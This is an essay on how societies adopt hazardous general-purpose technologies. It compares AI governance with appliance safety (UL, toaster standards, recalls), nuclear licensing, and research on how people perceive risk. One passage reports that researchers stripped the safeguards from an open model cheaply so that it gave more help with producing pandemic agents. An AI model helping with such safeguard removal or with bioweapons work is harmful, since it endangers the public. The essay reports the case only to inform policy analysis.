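# Adopting a technology that is useful and hazardous at once: AI, household appliances and nuclear reactors

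## What makes a useful and hazardous general-purpose technology hard to adopt?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a general-purpose technology, meaning that most of the economy can use it, it keeps improving, and it makes other inventions possible. Electricity and the steam engine are older examples. AI can also do serious harm, and much of that harm comes from the same abilities that make it useful. A model that writes good code can help a hospital build its booking system and help a thief break into it. A society that wants the benefits has to decide who may build such a technology, who may use it, what its makers must show beforehand, and who pays when something goes wrong.

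Generality makes these decisions harder because a rule for an AI model applies to everything the model does, from helping with a school essay to helping with a cyberattack. Lawmakers can't use such a rule to restrict attackers without also burdening the millions of people who only want help with an essay. Separate rules for each use avoid this problem, but they work better on hospitals and banks, which are open about what they are doing, than on attackers, who hide it.

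### Why the benefits and the dangers come together

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the usual definition of a general-purpose technology in their 1995 paper *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?*. Such a technology spreads into many industries, keeps improving for a long time, and makes inventors more productive in the industries that adopt it. They called this last property innovational complementarity. For example, a factory owner who buys electric motors can rearrange the whole factory around them, and better factories then create demand for better motors. *Analysis of key AI analogies* finds these hallmarks in both electricity and AI, but also a difference that matters for safety. Engineers understood how electric current behaves when they wired up homes, but they still poorly understand the inner workings of large neural networks.

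In export law, "dual use" describes civilian goods that also have military uses. This section uses the term in its wider sense, for anything that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) points out that the wider sense includes the kitchen knife, which accounts for at least half of knife crimes, though it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. The paper suggests a stricter test, which is whether a technology has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, through malice or negligence. This test excludes the kitchen knife. It still covers large language models, the kind of AI that produces text and code, partly because they work in so many contexts that nobody can foresee every misuse. That reason is in some tension with the test, because a potential for harm that nobody has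 foreseen is hard to demonstrate.

The physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that engineers can build the useful part of a technology without the hazardous part. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of virus design. Some gene therapies use an altered virus to carry their payload. To make such therapies work well, researchers must learn to control how a virus evades the immune system, how it spreads and how often it has lethal side effects, and the same knowledge would let someone make a virus more dangerous. Nielsen concludes that any deep enough understanding of nature is dual use.

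That seems right for tools that produce general understanding, as AI models of biology are meant to do. It is less convincing for narrow products, since a program that only sorts invoices has few dangerous uses. People may also know how to build a technology without having the materials. At least two people have worked out plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons, Nielsen notes, and the shortage of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, holds others back. Such a scarce input is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can control the technology.

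*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a thought experiment, imagines a technology with no chokepoint. Someone publishes a working design for a cheap, simple fusion generator, and people everywhere build it. Eventually some of them notice that anyone can use the same design to make a thermonuclear bomb in a garage. This can happen without anyone intending harm at the start, and no one can take the design back because sharing information is irreversible.

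### Rules before harm and rules after it

The law can act on a hazardous product before or after it causes harm. Before, a government can require a licence and refuse it until the applicant has shown that the product is safe. Afterwards, courts can make the maker pay compensation (liability), and regulators can order the maker to take the product back (a recall). Most industries are subject to some mix of the two approaches.

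Medicines are the familiar example of a product regulated before it causes harm. Carpenter (2024) calls this approval regulation and describes it as a minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants something similar for AI. He told Canadian members of parliament that a company should have to demonstrate to independent, government-appointed experts that the benefits of its system outweigh the harms (openparliament.ca).

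Carpenter sees several places where drug regulation fits AI badly. A pill is a fixed object, but the "product" in AI could be the trained model, its next update, or an application that another firm builds on it. Drug trials also look for harms that doctors can name and count, while advanced AI may cause harms that nobody has listed or given a probability. These are objections to copying drug regulation simplistically, and they don't rule out a licence designed differently.

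Liability rules apply after harm occurs, so they don't require lawmakers to predict it, and they encourage care if makers expect to pay. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* argues that makers should usually be liable even when customers misuse their products. Any single user can be careful with little effort, but among the many uses of a popular product, someone will be careless, and only the designer can make the product robust to that. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, took the opposite view in a passage that Willison (2024) posted. He compared an AI model to a web browser or a word processor, whose developers cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm. He argued that if developers were liable, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make such tools, so the law should regulate high-risk applications instead.

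Both arguments depend on who can prevent the harm. This is easy to answer for a toaster, because it can be misused in only a limited number of ways and the manufacturer can anticipate most of them. For a general-purpose tool, the answer depends on how well its built-in safeguards work, a technical matter that changes with the technology. Under either argument, liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm is very large.

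Howard's preference for rules about applications has a long precedent in electricity. *How should AI be regulated?* (The Spectator Australia, 2025) recounts that no industrial country set up a Department of Electricity to write a single code for all electrical equipment. Building codes cover house wiring, and product rules cover toasters. The article contrasts this with atomic energy, where one American agency ran weapons research, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety from 1946 until 1974. It blames that concentration for much of the later slowdown in reactor building and warns against repeating it with AI. The warning deserves attention, but the article reaches it by dismissing fears of malevolent superintelligence as closer to science fiction than to science. If a model might be dangerous before anyone has put it to a particular use, rules about applications would come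 too late to address that danger.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody then knows enough about its harms to justify the controls. By the time the harms are plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Licensing runs into the first problem, because the regulator must judge what has not yet happened, and liability runs into the second.

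Leaded petrol shows how long a useful technology can stay in use after its hazards appear. Engineers at General Motors found in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead stops an engine from knocking, and the treated fuel went on sale in 1923. The following year, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban, and recommended further study. Over the next half century, car makers designed engines around the fuel and refiners built plants to match, while evidence grew that even low doses of lead harm children's brains. The United States did not end sales for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

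Leaded petrol is a slightly imperfect example, because doctors in the 1920s already knew that lead was a poison. They lacked evidence about the effects of small doses over many years, and the companies selling the fuel had little reason to look for it. Nielsen groups leaded petrol with asbestos, the insecticide DDT and CFC refrigerants as cases where the inventors meant well and critics had little influence, because the benefits looked large and the harms were easy to dispute. Some of the ignorance that Collingridge described is therefore a choice, and earlier testing could reduce it.

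Even experts cannot foresee every hazard of a technology they design. In 1954, American weapons designers, who were among the best physicists in the world, set off a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. They expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would stay inert.

### The toaster and the reactor

Household appliances and nuclear reactors are at opposite ends of a scale of hazard. A faulty toaster may shock its owner or start a kitchen fire that occasionally spreads to the neighbours, but the harm is usually limited and falls mainly on the household that chose to buy it. Faults are also common enough for manufacturers to learn from them. Serious reactor accidents are rare, but one can harm many people who had no say in building the plant and leave land unusable for decades. There are also too few accidents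 for anyone to learn about safety by counting them.

Under the appliance model, anyone may use the product. Standards bodies write safety requirements, laboratories test samples, and the maker compensates customers or recalls the product after harm. Under the reactor model, the law forbids operation until the operator has shown a regulator that the risk is below a set limit. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, observes that the European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law, which puts it closer to the appliance model, while proposals about catastrophic risk tend to borrow from nuclear governance. According to *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies for AI, treating AI as a product can miss risks that arise while a model is still in development, before it goes on sale.

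Fortune (2023) reported on a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI is a machine and will no more come alive than a toaster will. That claim is about whether AI can have goals of its own. It does not settle where AI belongs on the scale from toasters to reactors, since a reactor has no goals either.

AI is hard to classify because a single model can belong with both household appliances and nuclear reactors. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) expects AI's ordinary effects to be governable by familiar means such as audits and liability, but its worst outcomes to be irreversible and global, like those of nuclear technology. A legislature can easily treat toasters and reactors differently because they are separate machines, but a household may be using the same AI model that worries a safety engineer.

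### Bomb, reactor and fuel

"AI is like nuclear technology" can mean three things. The first comparison is with the bomb and concerns rival states, which leads to talk of arms races, deterrence and treaties. The second is with the reactor and concerns how operators and regulators inside one country can prevent accidents at a hazardous installation. The third compares advanced computer chips to fissile material such as enriched uranium and concerns who should be able to obtain them. Hatz found all three in a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

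Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology have different weaknesses. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for competition in AI as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. Comparing AI chips to fissile material is partly sound, since few firms can make the chips. But chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they are not radioactive, and anyone can copy a trained model that its developer has released, which is not true of uranium. The works on domestic safety rules, which draw on reactors and other industries, are newer and more hopeful. Many of them argue that AI regulators can build on methods already proven in those industries.

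A politician who says "nuclear" may mean any of these, but the bomb tends to draw attention away from the others. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf complained that talk of nuclear war serves to justify exclusive licences for a few firms, or to divert regulators from present harms to speculative threats. Khlaaf thinks present harms also matter for distant ones, because failures in engineered systems compound. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In a podcast a few days later, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) asked why leading figures in AI so often invoke nuclear weapons, and argued that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

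The reactor comparison has defenders inside the AI industry. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reported that OpenAI's former safety lead wanted releases of the most advanced models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". This proposal is about engineering practice, and one can accept it without believing that AI is like a bomb.

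### How far AI has already spread

More than a billion people use AI as of December 2026. Many use it through a company's website or app, where the company can refuse a request, watch for misuse or withdraw a model. Companies don't have this control over open-weight models, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own equipment. The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the strongest commercial models, so an ability that only a few companies offer today may soon be free to download.

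The safeguards on an open AI model can be removed after it is downloaded. Nielsen describes how a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model so that it gave far more help with producing pandemic agents. Once people have copied a model, no one can recall it as a manufacturer would recall a faulty batch of toasters.

Societies can respond to such a hazard in three broad ways: restriction, norms and adaptation. Restriction uses law or physical control to limit who can build, hold or use the technology, as governments do with enriched uranium. Norms are rules that a profession, industry or community follows without being legally required to. In the 1970s, for example, biologists agreed to pause some genetic engineering experiments. Adaptation changes the rest of society so that the technology does less harm once it has spread. Nielsen's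 example is fire. No one has found a way to make a match that can't start a harmful fire, so people manage the danger with building codes, safer materials and alarms.

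## How do people judge whether a risk is worth taking, and do comparisons sway them?

People keep matches at home because they think the convenience is worth a small chance of fire. A society makes the same kind of judgement when it decides whether to restrict a technology, but it is harder to find out which risks a whole society will accept. Some researchers have tried to infer this from the risks people already take, and others have asked people directly.

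### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records to study which risks people consider worth taking. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in *Science*, he assumed that societies adjust by trial and error until a technology's deaths and benefits reach a tolerable balance. If so, the deaths people already tolerate show what they will accept. Economists call this approach revealed preference. For each activity, Starr compared the death rate per hour of exposure with the estimated yearly benefit per person in dollars.

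Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list three patterns that Starr reported. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as those of a dangerous sport, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk. And people seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. If these patterns held generally, a regulator could use a new technology's expected benefit, and whether people can avoid it, to calculate how safe it must be. Starr wanted to judge nuclear power this way, using as his benchmark the four deaths a year that he attributed to each million-kilowatt conventional power station.

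Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and found that risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones, rather than with its cube. Doubling the benefit would multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and by 64 for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to measure. The two new curves cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk changes with the benefit, and at one level of benefit the two risks are equal.

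The results also depend on how one measures a benefit. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen showed that measuring the utility industry's output instead gives about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

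Starr's other evidence for the cube relationship came from miners, who earned more where the work was more dangerous. But most of a miner's wage pays for labour, not danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the labour, the remaining pay rose roughly in a straight line with the risk. Starr had attached caveats to his results, and Otway and Cohen mainly objected that later writers were treating his formulas as laws of behaviour.

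People must know about a risk and have an alternative before their behaviour can show that they accept it, so a better formula would not fully solve the problem. Drivers bought leaded petrol for decades while knowing little about what it did to children, and Starr's method would count those purchases as acceptance. Someone who lives beside a polluting factory may be unable to afford to move. Otway and Cohen agreed with Starr that people care about being able to control or avoid a risk, but they doubted that anyone could quantify this from accident records.

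### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and how much risk would be acceptable for each. The participants generally thought that current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. But they called higher levels of risk acceptable for activities they considered more beneficial, as Starr had argued.

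In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the same research group compared lay people with experts. The lay groups were League members, college students and members of the Active Club, a business and community organisation, and the experts were 15 professional risk assessors. Everyone gave a score of 10 to the least risky of the 30 items and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky. Slovic reprinted the resulting ranks, in which 1 is the riskiest, in *Perception of Risk*, his 1987 review in *Science*.

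| Item | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Other electric power | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Home appliances | 29 | 27 | 27 | 22 |

League members put nuclear power and home appliances 28 places apart, at almost opposite ends of the list. The experts put them only two places apart, so they saw hardly any of the contrast that seems obvious to many people.

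The lay groups also disagreed with one another. The Active Club members were much less worried about nuclear power than the students were. All the groups were small and made up of Americans in the 1970s, and 15 experts cannot represent expert opinion in general. But the broad pattern lasted. *The perception gap* (2012), an article by Slovic in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that most radiation experts still consider nuclear power and nuclear waste less risky than the public does, but consider medical X-rays and radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas, more risky.

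### Dread and the unknown

The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean yearly deaths. The researchers found estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the items, and the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with them, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the lay groups, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.62. League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest item on the list even though they thought it killed the fewest people in an average year, so ignorance of the death toll does not explain their rating.

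Respondents were thinking partly about disastrous years. The researchers asked them how many times more people would die if next year were disastrous, and multiplied each person's estimate for an average year by the answer. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. *Rating the Risks* contrasts these figures with the US government's Reactor Safety Study, which estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and put the odds against it happening in the following year at about 2,000,000 to 1. That comparison is a little unfair to the public, because "prompt" leaves out people who would die of cancer years later, but many respondents still expected far worse accidents than the engineers did.

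All four groups also rated each item on nine characteristics, such as whether its risk is voluntary, controllable or new. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. People saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. They rated X-rays much more favorably, although X-rays are also radiation. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from how much people dreaded the hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to kill, and how many deaths they expected in normal and in disastrous years. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' risk ratings.

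Many of the characteristics are correlated. For example, people usually regard voluntary risks as familiar and controllable too. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated ratings, reduced the nine characteristics to two dimensions. Slovic called these dread risk and unknown risk in his 1987 review. A hazard scores high on dread risk if people find it uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. It scores high on unknown risk if they find it new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show its effects. Dread predicted people's policy views better than unknown risk did. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

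A hazard can score high on one dimension and low on the other. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article on a larger study of about 90 activities and technologies, reports that people saw dynamite as deadly but fairly controllable. They thought microwave ovens had delayed and poorly known effects, but also that using one was voluntary and unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so even a kitchen appliance can seem mysterious without seeming dreadful. Cars, which kill far more people than nuclear power, raised few of these concerns.

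AI was not on these lists, and its position would probably depend on which risk people had in mind. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has chosen to use it and can stop, much like the owner of a microwave oven. The risk that a stranger uses AI to design a virus, or that companies lose control of an advanced system, looks more like that of nuclear power on these scales, because it is involuntary, potentially catastrophic and new. Researchers who asked people only how risky "AI" is would get answers that mix the two kinds of risk.

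### The affect heuristic

Judging a technology's risks and benefits separately takes effort, so people may base both judgements on their overall feeling about it. Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic, where "affect" means a feeling that something is good or bad. People who like a technology would therefore judge its benefits to be high and its risks to be low, and people who dislike it would do the reverse.

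This would explain why people tend to rate riskier things as less beneficial, even though actual risk and benefit should tend to rise together because societies usually ban things that are dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested the explanation in two experiments, reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*.

In the first, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half of them had 5.2 seconds for each rating, which left little time for analysis. If feelings drive the ratings, the negative correlation between risk and benefit should be stronger under this time pressure. The correlation within each person's ratings averaged -0.45 with the time limit and -0.33 without it, but this is weak evidence because the difference only approached statistical significance.

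The second experiment is more informative because it changed what people knew. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. Each student's texts addressed either risk or benefit, and described it as either high or low. The low-risk text on nuclear power described a good safety record and close federal supervision. Students who read it lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of the benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss benefits.

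Responses varied a lot around the averages. Finucane and colleagues report that the texts moved the rating they were meant to move in only half of the 657 trials. In those trials, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not move 31% of the time, and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. So the affect heuristic describes a tendency that many people did not follow.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the same texts and a better statistical method. They confirmed the main result, except that telling people a technology had little benefit did not make them think it riskier. Judgements of risk were also easier to shift than judgements of benefit.

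Neither experiment proves that feelings are the cause. Someone who reads that a technology is safe might infer that it is better overall, and then report that overall judgment when asked about its benefits. Efendic and colleagues accept that this kind of explanation remains plausible. The effect matters for policy under either explanation, because a company that advertises only its AI model's usefulness may also persuade people that the model is safe, without offering any evidence about safety.

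### Is the public wrong?

Slovic argued in his 1987 review that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do, one that includes legitimate concerns that death counts omit. He rejected the interpretation of these studies that the public, unlike experts, relies on feelings rather than facts.

Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people at once. Both cause an average of 100 deaths a year, so a ranking by average deaths treats them as equal. But the second could destroy a city, along with the hospitals and families that would otherwise help the survivors. It also matters whether the people who died chose the risk, and who benefited from it. If the 100 people were mountaineers, they chose the danger and enjoyed the climbing, but if they lived near a chemical plant, owners who lived elsewhere chose for them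 and took the profit. Someone can consider the plant worse without misunderstanding the statistics. Deciding that only the number of deaths matters is a moral choice, and engineering expertise gives no special authority to make it.

Slovic offered another defence that applies well to new technologies. A train crash may kill many people without alarming the public for long, because people understand trains. A small accident in a poorly understood system causes more alarm because people take it as a sign that worse may follow. This can be good reasoning, because if experts have said that an accident is almost impossible and it then happens, their other estimates deserve less trust.

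These defences do not cover everything in the surveys. An expectation of 100,000 deaths in a bad nuclear year is a factual claim and can be wrong. Dread can also do harm if it leads a government to spend heavily on a rare hazard when the same money could have saved more people from a common one, such as road accidents. It seems best to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Evidence can correct a belief about how many people an accident would kill, but it cannot show someone that they ought not to mind being exposed without their consent.

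### What a comparison can change

Nuclear engineers have often tried to calm people with comparisons. Slovic's 1987 review discusses the claim that living near a nuclear plant for a year is as risky as driving an extra three miles. He objected that this claim, even if accurate, ignores differences that people care about. Drivers choose to drive, and a car crash cannot contaminate a region. He was more hopeful in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, where he wrote that comparing nuclear risks with other risks can help reduce fear of radiation. But he also stressed that acceptance depends on whether people trust those who manage the technology and see a direct benefit to themselves. The two positions are compatible, because a comparison can correct someone's estimate of a risk without answering their other objections to it.

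The low-risk text in the Oregon experiment made such a comparison, stating that nuclear power had an accident rate similar to that of other ways of producing electricity. The students' average rating of the risk fell by less than one point and remained above the middle of the scale. The text also mentioned government inspectors and the lack of injuries at Three Mile Island, the site of the worst American reactor accident, so the comparison can account for only part of that small change.

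"AI is like a nuclear reactor" is an analogy, which is a different kind of comparison from one that gives the size of a risk. An analogy points out that a new thing resembles a familiar one in some respects and suggests that they are alike in a further respect. The argument here is that reactors are complex and can fail catastrophically, and advanced AI is also complex and might fail catastrophically, so it should need a licence as reactors do. The argument is good if those are the reasons licensing suits reactors. It is weaker if licensing works for reactors because there are only a few hundred of them and each stays in one place. The toaster analogy needs the same check, since no one can recall a copied model the way a manufacturer recalls a toaster.

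Analogies also affect which questions people ask. The sociologist Claudia Schwarz-Plaschg studied the debate over nanotechnology, which people compared with asbestos and with genetically modified crops. She argued in 2018 that an analogy helps people imagine what a new technology might do but also narrows what they imagine, and that advocates choose analogies to justify the policies they favour. For example, the asbestos comparison makes people think of a hidden danger to workers' lungs, and the crop comparison of a public that rejects a product. Matthijs Maas, who compiled the Institute for Law & AI's survey of AI analogies, warns that such comparisons can shape policy before anyone has checked whether they fit. A legislature can reduce this risk by considering several analogies and asking where each one fails.

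The research on feelings suggests that the word "nuclear" could also have an effect. Efendic and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin, in which people evaluated nuclear power more negatively than solar power because of the feelings they already had about it. If such feelings carry over to whatever a technology is compared with, comparing AI to a reactor might make it seem more dangerous and less useful, and comparing it to a toaster might make it seem safer and more useful. But the Oregon experiment and its replication described each technology without comparing it to a more frightening one, and they measured ratings of risk and benefit, not support for a law. They therefore don't show how much a nuclear analogy changes support for regulating AI.

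## How did electrical appliances become safe enough for every home?

Americans who ranked hazards for psychologists in the 1970s put home appliances near the bottom. People in the 1880s had good reason to fear electricity. Early in that decade, New England insurers counted 23 fires within six months among some 65 textile mills that had installed electric lights. In New York, companies ran badly insulated power lines above the streets, tangled with telegraph wires. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire there, and a lunchtime crowd watched his body hang overhead for most of an hour.

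Nobody kept national counts of such accidents at the time, so the full decline is impossible to chart. The National Fire Protection Association, an American standards body, estimates that electrical failures contributed to about 46,700 US home fires a year between 2015 and 2019, which killed about 390 people annually. That is roughly one fire each year for every 2,600 households. Cotton dust makes a mill burn more easily than a house, but this can hardly explain so large a difference. The deaths also show that people accepted electricity in their homes even though it never became harmless.

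### Insurers, codes and courts

Fire insurers had a strong motive to act because they paid for the damage. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, and the fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. A badly designed smokestack did catch fire there, and 17 people died, according to Scientific American's *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*.

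Merrill then opened a one-room laboratory in Chicago to test electrical devices. Two insurers' associations supported it, and its measuring equipment cost $350, according to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, a company history on Encyclopedia.com. Merrill signed the first test report on March 24, 1894, according to Brady's *129 Years*. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), named after the insurance underwriters who backed it. UL wrote or sponsored most of these accounts, so they may overstate Merrill's role.

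Insurers had a financial reason to want honest testing, since they would lose money if the laboratory passed a dangerous device. Manufacturers wanted the laboratory's approval because insurers could refuse to cover a building full of untested equipment.

Safe devices still needed safe wiring. By 1895 American electricians faced five competing sets of wiring rules. Insurers, engineers and manufacturers met in New York in 1896 to agree on a single set, and published it in 1897 as the National Electrical Code. Cities and states later wrote the code into law. It keeps changing as people learn about hazards and remedies. In the 1970s, for example, the code began to require a device that cuts the power within a fraction of a second when current leaks through someone's body.

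Courts and Congress acted later. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California ruled in the case of William Greenman, who had been hit in the head by a piece of wood from his home power tool, that the manufacturer of a defective product must pay for injuries it causes even if nobody proves that the manufacturer was careless. Most other states adopted similar rules. Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972, 78 years after Merrill's first report. The commission can order recalls and write compulsory standards, but the law requires it to rely on voluntary standards where those work.

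Society could afford to take so long because every fire left enough survivors, buildings and money to apply its lesson.

### The appliance model, applied to a toaster

Engineers start from a list of known failures. One serious failure is a toaster that doesn't switch off, so the bread catches fire. UL 1026, UL's standard for household cooking appliances, therefore requires a second cut-off with its own electrical contacts.

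Intertek's *SUN*, a notice from the testing company to its clients, describes how to test a toaster's backup shut-off control. A tester fills three sample toasters with slices of white bread weighing about 25 grams each and selects the darkest setting, plus any extra time for frozen bread. The tester then measures how long each toaster runs before its main control switches it off. The backup must cut the power no more than 30 seconds after the longest of the three times, and no single fault may disable both controls. A manufacturer can leave out the backup only if the toaster, with every cut-off disabled, can run for 30 minutes without setting the food alight.

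Warnings address some of the remaining hazards. The manual must tell people not to insert metal foil, cover the toaster or leave it unattended, according to a later Intertek notice. If the samples pass testing, the manufacturer may put a certification mark on the whole production run.

Even this process is slow. UL revised the standard in January 2016, and Intertek first gave manufacturers of already certified products until September 2017 to comply. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2016), as amended in January 2017, removed toasters from that deadline. Their new deadline was November 2020, nearly five years after UL wrote the requirement.

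Recalls deal with the faults that testing misses. The American manufacturer Toastmaster found that a defective switch could keep the heating elements on in one of its four-slice models. CPSC's *Toastmaster Recalls Four-Slice Toasters* reports that the company traced the problem to 8,857 toasters made between April and June 1989 and offered to replace them all before anyone had reported a fire or an injury. A year later, owners had returned only 7% of them, according to CPSC's *Low Return Rate Prompts Second Notice* (1991).

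A manufacturer may also dispute that its product is defective. Between 1994 and 1996, Black & Decker sold about 224,000 toasters with a glass door that opened automatically at the end of the cycle. If the food was burning, the toaster pushed it out into the kitchen. The CPSC sued the company after 242 reported fires, about one for every 930 toasters sold. The fires had caused two minor injuries.

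These cases show what the appliance model needs:

- **Bounded failures.** The Black & Decker fires could spread to kitchen cabinets, but not to a whole country.
- **Visible failures.** Anyone can see that a toaster is on fire, and owners complain.
- **Traceable failures.** Toastmaster could name the months of production, and Black & Decker's customers could recognise their model by its "OPEN" button.
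- **Correctable failures.** A manufacturer can replace a switch, although the 7% return rate shows how poorly this works once products are in people's kitchens.

AI meets these conditions unevenly. A company can correct a model on its own servers for every user at once, which an appliance manufacturer can't do, but it can't recall downloaded copies. Some failures are hard to see. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a program made the decision or that it made a mistake.

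### Regulating the blender instead of the motor

Like Jeremy Howard, many people who favour the appliance model for AI want the law to regulate uses, not the technology itself. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research group, made this argument when he opposed California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of large AI models to assess the models' safety and be able to shut them down. Its sponsor said it covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on adapting one (Fortune, 2024).

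Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argues that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and society would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. Inspecting a motor also can't reveal whether a blender is safe, a point Ng credits to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have since argued that AI is a "normal technology".

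The argument for regulating finished products, rather than the motors or AI models inside them, is strong for ordinary products such as blenders. It also applies to an AI system that reads X-rays, whose safety depends on the scanner, the patients and the doctors who check its output, so regulators have to examine it in use. The argument is weaker for weapons. Someone who has a motor and wants a guided bomb still needs explosives and a guidance system, which gives the authorities other chances to intervene. But someone who wants malicious software may need only a capable AI model and a computer. The model is then both the motor and most of the finished product, and there is no manufacturer in between for the law to regulate.

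Ng was also criticising an early version of the bill, which legislators later amended. Marcus replied in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* that the bill let the state's attorney general sue only in extreme circumstances, and that makers of cars, aircraft and medicines already face liability. Manufacturers are normally liable for defective products but not for a customer's deliberate crimes, so the disagreement is partly about whether a model that helps a criminal is defective.

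California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, though he supported its safety objectives (Kohler and Klaus, 2024). A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and the liability for catastrophic harm that Ng opposed, but it still regulates AI developers, who correspond to the motor makers in his analogy.

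### The EU AI Act as product-safety law

The European Union started closer to Ng's position. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their use. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that the core of the Act comes from the EU's rules for products such as toys and lifts. Under those rules, a manufacturer must show that a product meets essential requirements before selling it, a step called conformity assessment, and then put a CE mark on it. National authorities watch the market afterwards and can order a recall.

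The Act sorts uses of AI into risk tiers. It bans a few, such as social scoring and, with some exceptions, inferring people's emotions at work or school. It regulates "high-risk" uses, which include AI safety components in products such as lifts, and AI in eight sensitive areas such as hiring and education. Most other uses are unregulated, apart from some disclosure requirements. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on representative data, keep records, allow human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

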